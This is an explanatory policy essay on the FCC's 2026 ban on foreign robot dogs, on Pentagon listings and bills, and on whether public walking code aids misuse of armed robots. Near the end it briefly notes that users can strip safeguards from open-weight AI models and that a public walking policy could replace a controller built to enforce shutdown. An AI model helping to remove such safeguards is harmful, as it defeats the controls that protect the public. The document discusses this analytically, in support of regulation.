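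### Which robots the ban covers

The ban applies to "advanced robotic devices", and the definition names quadrupeds as an example. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reproduces the definition's conditions, and a robot must meet all of them to be covered.

| Condition | Does a Go2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground | Yes |
| It operates at a distance from a person, on commands or in response to sensor data | Yes, whether or not someone is steering |
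| It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station | Yes, at about 15 kg |
| It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings | Yes |
| It has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second | Yes, through Wi-Fi |
| It runs software, on board or remotely, for navigation or movement, perception, data collection or remote control | Yes |

Almost any commercial robot dog meets these conditions. A foreign-made copy of the research robot MiNI-Q would not be covered, because it weighs only 270 g. The definition also excludes drones, connected cars, medical devices and robot arms bolted to a factory floor, among other things.

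The last condition includes "AI or machine-learning model weights", which could describe a walking policy. But the condition only helps determine which machines the ban covers. A file of weights on a website isn't a mobile device and doesn't need FCC authorisation.

The definition of "foreign-produced" comes from the Buy American rules for government purchases. A robot counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The company's nationality doesn't matter, so Ghost Robotics can make a domestic robot even though its majority owner is South Korean, and a robot that an American company designs in Boston but builds in Shenzhen is foreign.

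### Models already on sale

Shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The ban depends on when a model was authorised rather than when a unit was made, so a Go2 made next year can enter the country if its model was authorised before that date. A new model that was unauthorised on 28 July can't go on sale, even if units were already in an American warehouse.

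Under rules in force since December 2025, a maker can't modify equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorised it earlier. Without an exception, Unitree couldn't have sent American owners patches for the security flaws that the ban was supposed to protect people from. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029.

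The waiver covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including those that fix vulnerabilities or keep a robot working. It is less clear whether it covers a new version of the stock controller that only makes the robot faster.

The waiver does not cover hardware changes, which will gradually become a problem for old models as their parts go out of production. In October 2026 the FCC let a company change the hardware of an already authorised robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received a waiver for its factory robots, which is presumably the same case.

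Existing authorisations may not be permanent. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the FCC has proposed ending imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had previously approved. The FCC has not proposed this for robot dogs.

### Conditional approval

A foreign maker can ask the Pentagon to exempt a model or a whole class of robots. For drones and routers the Department of Homeland Security can also grant exemptions, but for robots only the Pentagon can. Applications are due by 1 January 2028.

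An applicant has to disclose everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, the nationalities of its directors, any foreign government support, and the origin of every component and the robot's software. It must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for investment, hiring and factory floor space, then report its progress every quarter. The Pentagon has no deadline for deciding, and its decisions are final, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Morrison Foerster's lawyers say a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to get approval, even if it promises to build an American factory.

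### Four buyers and makers

A police department like Topeka's, which already has three Unitree robots, can buy more of the same model if the FCC authorised that model before the ban. It can't buy a model that Unitree releases next year unless Unitree gets an approval, which is unlikely. The ban may or may not cover Unitree's new wheeled AS2-W, so a buyer would have to look up its FCC identification number. A dealer who sells an unauthorised robot risks fines and seizure of the goods. The federal government is exempt from these restrictions, so the ban restricts Topeka's police more than it restricts the FBI.

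A university laboratory with an old Go2 can keep the robot, install Unitree's updates and, if it has the EDU version, run its own walking policies. It can also import spare motors and batteries, because the ban doesn't cover parts sold separately. Getting a newer robot is harder. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* mentions an exception for small batches of unauthorised devices for product development and testing, but only if nobody markets or sells them. This exception helps a manufacturer with a prototype more than a laboratory that has to buy its robots.

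For an American maker that uses Chinese motors, the outcome depends on arithmetic. Suppose a robot built in Ohio contains $10,000 worth of components, including twelve Chinese motors at $300 each, and everything else is American. The domestic share is

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 12 \times 300}{10{,}000} = 64\%$$

and the robot counts as foreign. If the motors cost $275 each, the share is 66% and the robot counts as domestic, but only until the threshold rises in 2029. Cheaper Chinese motors therefore make it easier to pass the test, which is an odd result for a rule meant to reduce dependence on foreign parts.

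Makers may be able to avoid the calculation because, as Morgan Lewis points out, the Buy American rules generally waive the 65% test for commercial off-the-shelf products, though the robot must still be made in the United States. However, a product normally has to sell in substantial quantities to count as off-the-shelf, and a new robot can't be sold until the FCC authorises it. An established maker is therefore better placed than a start-up to claim this exception, but even it may struggle to do so for a new model.

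Makers in allied countries are not automatically exempt, but their robots can be approved. Components from allies count as foreign, although separate Pentagon purchasing rules treat many of them as domestic. The first robots to be approved were four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish company best known for garden machinery, on 9 September 2026. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) lists no expiry date for them. ANYbotics could apply for approval of a future ANYmal in the same way. Switzerland is not a formal American ally, but Swiss drones have been approved. ANYbotics is a small company and may have more difficulty with the American factory.

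### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon had already put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The legal definition covers companies that the Chinese army owns or controls, and companies that contribute to China's defence industry through its policy of combining civilian and military technology. The listing therefore doesn't prove that Unitree sold robots to the army.

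Listing mainly affects military contracts. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has generally been barred from signing contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it generally can't buy their products through middlemen either. Components inside other companies' products are exempt. In 2023 the US Army planned to buy two Go2s, which would be much harder now.

The list doesn't stop police forces, universities or private citizens from buying Unitree's robots, and it doesn't freeze the company's assets. But it may put off investors and customers wary of a company that the Pentagon associates with the Chinese military.

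China announced countermeasures on 22 June. These can't have been a response to the FCC's robot ban, which came five weeks later.

### Bills on federal purchases

The FCC's ban exempts the federal government, a gap that several members of Congress want to close. Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or operating robots from foreign adversaries. A Fox News opinion article, *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen*, describes the act as a bill about humanoids. But the radio station WFMD, in what appears to be a report on the same bill, describes restrictions on "unmanned ground vehicle systems", a term that could easily include robot dogs.

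The bill would also cover contractors and federal grants. Topeka's police could still buy an authorised Unitree robot with the city's money but not with a federal grant. Agencies would have a year after the bill became law to stop using the robots they already own.

| Measure | Last known status | Main harm it addresses | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List entry | In force since 28 July 2026 | Spying, remote takeover and dependence on foreign supply | Import and sale of new foreign-made models |
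| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Unitree added in June 2026 | Military money and business going to China's defence industry | Pentagon purchases from listed companies |
| American Security Robotics Act | Pending in June 2026 | Spying on federal agencies | Federal purchase, use and funding |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Security risks from rivals' robots | Imports, after a security review |
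| House defence bill, section 163 | In the bill in August 2026 | Risks from adversaries' humanoids | Humanoids, not robot dogs |

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require security agencies to review foreign humanoids and robot dogs (Washington Times, 2026). The FCC's ban achieved much of this without an act of Congress. Cleary's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) also covers the humanoid provision in the House defence bill.

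### Armed robots and public code

None of these measures would stop someone from arming an American-made robot dog. A company in Pennsylvania could put a rifle on a domestic robot, and the robot would stay off the Covered List because it was made in the US. Special operations troops can receive CODiAQ because the FCC's ban doesn't apply to federal purchases, and neither the Pentagon's list nor the bills restrict weapons on American robots. The FCC's ban may make it harder for Americans to arm future Unitree models, but only because those models won't be on sale, and anyone can still buy an authorised Go2.

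The measures don't restrict walking code either, so laboratories may still publish and download it. An American laboratory can download Unitree's training code and run the resulting policy on an American robot without making the robot foreign. A new Chinese robot remains banned even if it runs a policy from MIT. However, when a foreign maker applies for conditional approval, the Pentagon considers the origin of the robot's software as part of the risk, which affects what the maker installs.

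### Is the ban justified?

The case for the ban is strongest where a robot works in a sensitive place. A police robot films inside people's homes, and one at a power station could map the site for an attacker. Testing each model before it goes on sale wouldn't fully remove these risks, because the manufacturer can change the software later. Buyers who don't trust the manufacturer therefore have a reason to avoid even a robot that passes every test.

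A separate worry is dependence on Chinese companies, which make most of the world's robot dogs. Under China's new licence requirement, its government can slow exports of the more capable ones. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, an American trade group, called the threat "real and documented" and the restrictions necessary, according to UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears*. Some of the group's members stand to gain from less foreign competition.

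The ban is badly matched to the risk of hacking. It lets shops keep selling old Unitree models, including any with known flaws, while blocking newer ones that might be safer. It also treats a Swiss robot like a Chinese one until the Pentagon decides otherwise. IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that some people regard the policy as "market protectionism" more than security. The conditions for approval partly support this view, because the size of an American factory doesn't affect whether someone can hack the robot. It does affect dependence, which the government openly gave as one of its two reasons for the ban.

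The most practical objection to the ban comes from researchers who rely on cheap robots, because many laboratories can't afford Western ones. These laboratories can use authorised models for now, but over time their equipment will fall behind what laboratories elsewhere can buy. This could slow the research that an American robot industry needs. A protected market may attract investors, but it doesn't by itself provide affordable motors and magnets. According to the Fox News article, manufacturers can't yet make these competitively outside China's supply chain.

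Unitree says that it makes civilian products and doesn't obtain private data without the user's permission. That addresses the accusation of spying, but the worry about dependence would remain even if every Unitree robot were secure. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate over the ban. If it does so by restricting motors or other parts, American makers that passed the 65% test with some Chinese components could be unable to build their robots.

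## What public walking software changes for misuse and regulation

Export licences, import bans and the state bills against armed robots do not cover public walking code. That is a serious gap only if the code lets people do harm they couldn't do otherwise. The code adds almost nothing for someone who buys a robot dog, because the robot can already walk. It adds more for a company or an army that builds its own robots, though it probably just saves them time.

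### Subtracting what people can already do

AI researchers have long argued about whether to publish the weights of large AI models, and one of their methods also works for robots. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as a web search. Misuse uplift is the same subtraction for one particular user. The test has six steps:

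1. **Name the threat.** Say who would misuse the release, how, and with what resources. An army and a man in a garage need separate answers.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Work out what this user could do without the release.
3. **Describe the existing defences,** both technical and legal.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk,** given the answers so far.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against it,** since defences also change.
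6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.**

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They then applied the steps to two examples and got opposite results. Open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that. But they added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because people with little skill could now make images of a specific person, and there were already victims.

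According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was a high-level consensus by January 2025 on judging openness this way. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should apply a stricter limit to published weights than to a model they can still withdraw, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. They also expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models need so much computing power. Walking policies run on a small hobby computer, so computing power doesn't restrict their misuse in the same way. However, a walking policy only controls leg movement, so it can contribute to fewer kinds of harm than a large AI model.

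Simple arithmetic shows which users to worry about. Let $w$ be someone's chance of getting working walking software and $o$ his chance of getting everything else that an armed robot needs, and assume that the two are independent. If a public release raises $w$ from $w_0$ to $w_1$, the uplift is

$$U = (w_1 - w_0)\,o$$

Someone who buys a Go2 gets walking software with it, so their chance of having such software without public code, $w_0$, is practically 1, and the uplift is practically zero however good the public code is. For someone who builds a robot at home, to use invented numbers, public code might raise the chance of having working software, $w$, from 0.1 to 0.6. If their chance of managing everything else is 0.05, the uplift is $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, or 2.5 percentage points. Whatever the exact numbers, public code matters most to people who lack walking software but have nearly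 everything else.

### What an armed robot needs

| Need | Usual source | Does public walking code supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A shop, a reseller or the user's own factory | No |
| Walking | The stock controller | Yes, if the robot accepts commands to its joints |
| Radio link | Comes with the robot | No |
| Payload | A separate supplier | No |
| Operator | Somebody the user trains | No |
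| Upkeep | Spare parts, batteries and a mechanic | No |

Public code supplies one of the six, and a commercial robot already has that one.

Keeping a robot dog running requires spare parts such as motors, and better software can't make up for a shortage of them. Ghost Robotics moved its motor supply from China to South Korea two years ago, but it still has trouble avoiding Chinese magnets and some metal parts, its founder told Martina.

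### Lone attackers and the Thermonator

A person acting alone could buy a small robot dog and steer it the same day without downloading a locomotion controller. They would also have simpler ways to hurt people, including guns and cars. Existing defences, such as gun laws and police work, don't depend on how the robot walks.

The best evidence on private use is the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back. Throwflame, an Ohio flamethrower company, began selling it in April 2024 for $9,420. The owner steers it by remote control, and it can throw a flame about 30 feet (9 m). Throwflame suggests using it to clear land, melt snow or entertain people. American federal law doesn't treat flamethrowers as firearms, and few states restrict them, so most Americans can order one.

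The robot carrying Throwflame's flamethrower looks like one of Unitree's Go models. If so, it came with walking software, and Throwflame didn't need a public training pipeline. A small company could therefore legally sell a dangerous robot to the public without solving any problem in robotics. Withholding walking code wouldn't have stopped this product, but a law against armed robots might have.

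There is no publicly known attack with a Thermonator. That is mildly reassuring, but it's hard to conclude much without knowing how many people own one. Most buyers presumably want one for the spectacle.

### Armed groups and small states

Armed groups have had years to choose between drones and walking robots, and they have chosen drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from small commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican drug cartels later used drones in similar ways. There is no comparable record of armed groups using robot dogs. A drone is cheaper and much faster than a robot dog, and it doesn't get stuck in rubble.

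Small states also seem to prefer drones to robot dogs. Haiti's government has attacked gangs in Port-au-Prince with explosive drones since March 2025, more than a year before Salvadoran troops brought armed robot dogs to the city. The drones have killed people, but there is no public evidence that the robot dogs have fired a shot there.

Drones can't fully replace robot dogs, though, since a robot dog lasts longer and can carry more up a flight of stairs. A group that wanted these abilities would get them from the stock controller, so even then public walking code adds little.

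Police forces and small armies could perhaps make better use of public walking software by hiring an engineer to train a controller for their own payload. Topeka's police and the Salvadoran army seem to have managed without doing this. For both, money and parts are greater obstacles than software.

### Major armies

A major army is the user most likely to build a new robot, which has no stock controller, but it also has the engineers and the time to write one. Public code may have helped Norinco's engineers avoid some mistakes on the robot wolves, but a company that designs tanks is unlikely to have given up without it.

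For such a user, uplift is better measured in months saved than in new abilities, though there are no public figures for how many months. Zakka and colleagues needed less than eight weeks for six kinds of robot, so competent engineers probably aren't delayed for long, although this team could build on years of open research.

American laboratories also benefit from using the same pipelines, some of which the US military paid for. A spokesperson for the Army Research Laboratory told Martina that the Army's robot research had strengthened American robotics more broadly, even though Unitree had benefited from it too.

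### When public code would matter more

Drones are also the best argument against this relaxed view. Many people build drones from cheap parts and install ArduPilot, a free autopilot that began as a hobby project. Ukraine's security service reportedly used it in June 2025, when drones hidden in lorries attacked bombers at Russian air bases. ArduPilot still matters even though shop-bought drones come with their own autopilots, because the drones people build themselves have no stock controller.

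The same could happen with robot dogs, since companies have already sold copies of the Mini Cheetah and its actuators. Someone who builds or buys the hardware needs software for it, and public code is the obvious place to look.

Building a robot to run public code makes little economic sense at present. Twelve of Katz's actuators cost about $3,600 in parts, more than twice the price of a complete Go2. A legged robot is also much harder to build than a drone, which has four propellers and no leg joints. And a control policy often fails on a real robot until someone measures the robot's motors and retrains the policy. But the price comparison depends on cheap robots being on sale. If sanctions or licences made finished robots scarce, more people would have a reason to build their own, so these restrictions could increase the uplift from public code.

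**Unusual loads** are another case where public software offers a real advantage. Liu and colleagues mounted an arm on Unitree's B1 and trained a controller that infers from the robot's recent movements how its weight and balance have changed. But their robot walked slowly and shook in some poses, and the stock controllers of larger models can already handle most of what armies have put on robot dogs so far.

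**Replacing a restricted controller** could become more important if the law changes. Suppose a government required every stock controller to prevent the robot from walking in certain places, or to shut down on command. An owner with low-level access could remove the restriction by installing a public walking policy. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations like this one, where the uplift from public software is no longer zero. As with remote disabling, the remedy would be to put the restriction in the motor electronics.

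New manufacturers are the most convincing case of public walking software making a difference. A firm that has a factory, motors and customers but no controller could use a public pipeline to reach the market sooner, and some of those firms will sell to armies. But a factory is harder to get than a controller. Martina attributes China's lead partly to the concentration of motor and gear suppliers around Hangzhou, and a company with access to those suppliers can usually hire somebody who knows reinforcement learning.

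Judging each release against everything already public makes each one look harmless, even if all of them together have made a large difference. The uplift would be much bigger if measured against a world with no open research on legged robots, where cheap robot dogs might not exist yet. That is a fair criticism of how researchers decided what to release in the past, but it doesn't help much with the next release, because the earlier research is already public.

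### Does AI make robot dogs easier to misuse?

All of this depends on public code taking skill to use. AI models could reduce the skill needed, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tested how much they help.

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and had them use robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first steered the robots with the manufacturer's handset, then wrote their own control programs using the camera and lidar, and finally tried to make the robots find and fetch the ball on their own. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

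Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest connection method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team had to teach its robot to walk. The team with Claude once told its robot to go forward at 1 m/s for five seconds, and the robot nearly hit the other team's table. The command contained only a speed and a time, so the robot's own controller must have moved the legs.

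The experiment lasted one day and involved only two teams. The participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have struggled more than most people would, and the experiment may exaggerate the benefit for ordinary people. It also used an expensive version of the Go2. dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog* gives its price as $16,900, more than ten times that of the basic version.

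In a sequel with the same name, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but otherwise didn't help. The model took less than ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the other team. It still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but then knocked the ball about clumsily. Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control of the legs.

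*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could control a robot with and without a ready-made walking policy. When the models had to command the joints themselves, they mostly failed, even though the simulation was paused while they were thinking. Real-time control would have required about 83 answers a second, and the models took several seconds for each one. They did much better when the walking policy moved the legs and they only chose the speed and direction. Even then, the best model scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks. On a real Go2, no model completed a single lap of the office corridors. One walked the robot into a bin and dragged the bin along, and another headed for the reflection of its target in a glass door.

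The models could also train controllers. Given four hours, a graphics card and a prepared training setup, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the best locomotion policies. They still fall short of robotics engineers, since no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. But the results suggest that an AI model may soon do the work for which people now download a training pipeline.

Newer language models are better at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model reached its destination in every navigation attempt,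 but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In July, models needed a pretrained policy to control a humanoid, so these probably relied on one for walking too.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the best system's relative ability on its index of robot control grew more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. Two general language models now lead the index, ahead of every system designed for robots.

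AI models therefore lower the skill needed to program a robot dog, but so far mainly for the layers above walking. Berman and colleagues write that a model needs "only access to a competent controller" to act in the world. Every commercial robot dog already contains such a controller, so keeping walking policies secret would mostly deprive people who build their own robots.

AI can give the same help with drones. In *project pilot*, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether 15 AI models could make a small drone find and follow a person in an office. On four of the task's five parts in simulation, the best model, Claude Fable 5, beat a baseline set by humans working with AI. It then flew a real drone into a wall after mistaking the wall for a doorway. If AI makes robots easier to misuse, drones are likely to be a bigger problem than robot dogs because they are cheaper and more common.

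An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests to help arm a robot and block people who keep asking. This doesn't work for models with public weights because, as Tse and colleagues note, users can remove their safeguards. Even so, refusing and blocking can target a person's purpose, which no restriction on walking code can do.

### Four ways to restrict the code

Suppose that a laboratory or a government still wanted to limit walking software. It would have four main options.

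| Option | Main cost | Whom it might stop | What public copies do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the weights | Other researchers can't easily check the result | People who can't train a policy | They can use an older policy |
| Release in stages | Outside researchers have to wait | Most people, but only for a while | There is little reason to wait for the new version |
| Forbid military use in the licence | Lawful defence and rescue projects stay away | Companies and universities that respect licences | Older code keeps its permissive licence |
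| Review before publication | Delay and extra work for every project | Researchers whose institutions take part | The review covers only new work |

Withholding weights makes sense for a large language model, which is very expensive to train. Tse and colleagues note that most publicly released frontier models come without their training pipeline, so a user who lacks the weights cannot recreate the model. In robotics, the pipeline is often public. *nanoG1*, a free project for the Unitree G1, trains a walking policy from scratch in 58.9 seconds on one graphics card, down from 6.1 hours six days earlier. Withholding the weights of such a policy would delay a competent user by about a minute.

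A laboratory could also withhold the training code. That would be a more serious obstacle for a beginner, but also for every student, and legged_gym, Isaac Lab and their many copies would still be available.

**Staged release** gives the developer time to watch for misuse before everyone has access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way between February and November 2019, because it was worried about disinformation. In August, two recent graduates published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still holding back. A walking policy would be far easier to reproduce. It is also unclear what the developer would watch for, since an army that used the policy in a robot wouldn't report it.

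A staged release could still make sense for something really new, such as a controller that lets very cheap robots do what only expensive ones can do now. The developer could first give it to a few laboratories and ask them what else it makes possible. But restricting the release would bring an American developer's code under export rules.

Licences that forbid military use appeal to many researchers as a way to keep publishing while stating a moral position. Some AI developers already use licences with lists of forbidden purposes. Kapoor and colleagues consider such restrictions hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore, and Meta's experience supports this view. The licence for Meta's Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of the models for military purposes. Days later Meta made an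 exception for American defence agencies.

To enforce a licence that bans military use or weapons, the developer would have to discover a violation, prove it and sue, possibly in the country whose army committed it. The licence would have more effect on universities and on companies with lawyers, some of which work on things that most people would welcome, such as bomb disposal. A rule broad enough to exclude armies would also exclude many of these groups, and a narrower ban on weapons would lead to arguments about what counts as a weapon. Open-source projects might also be unable to include code with either restriction.

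The code of conduct for the ArduPilot autopilot commits its developers not to knowingly help anyone turn it into a weapon, but the software's licence doesn't restrict users. ArduPilot was still used in the war in Ukraine, though the rule does let a developer refuse when someone asks for help with a weapon. A walking-software project could adopt the same rule with almost no effort.

Review before publication has a precedent in biology. In late 2011, an American advisory board asked two research teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared within months. The risk of a pandemic arguably justified that delay. A delay would be much harder to justify for the hundreds of robotics papers a similar board would have to read, most of which describe ways to make a robot trip slightly less often.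 Unitree and hobbyists could also keep publishing without review.

A short check would be more proportionate. A university or conference could ask whether a release contains anything designed for a weapon, such as software that aims or fires. The answer would be no for nearly all walking projects, and giving it would take a minute. The few exceptions would deserve a closer look, because robot dogs don't come with that kind of software.

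### Rules on weapons and their users

The basic difficulty with restricting code is that dangerous and harmless users download the same file. Rules about weapons avoid this problem. A ban on armed robots would cover the Thermonator's successors whether they ran Unitree's controller, a publicly released control policy or code written by an AI model, so public copies of walking code wouldn't weaken the ban.

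The police usually find out about an armed robot only after someone has built it, and an extra charge under such rules won't deter a person planning a murder. A company that wants to sell armed robots openly has much more to lose, so a ban would probably work best against businesses. It would also need careful exceptions, as the dispute over police robots in California showed.

The important questions for police and armies are who may order the use of force and who can review it afterwards. The Los Angeles policy on robot dogs and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons do not restrict walking software, and restricting it would not make either one work better.

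Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts blinding lasers, landmines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate that ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The draft covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and limiting the rest, for example by restricting where and for how long they may operate.

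No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, though the United Nations Secretary-General called for a binding one by 2026. The proposal has wide support, but the experts work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia voting against. The Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, but a treaty wouldn't bind the main military powers if they refused to join.

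Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most of the armed robot dogs seen so far, because as far as anyone knows, people chose their targets and fired their weapons. Under the existing laws of war, a soldier who fires a rifle mounted on a robot dog must distinguish fighters from civilians just as he would with the rifle in his hands, and his commander is responsible for the order. The treaty would become important for robot dogs if armies let software choose whom to shoot. It would then have to regulate the software that recognises targets and controls the gun, but it could exclude the walking controller.
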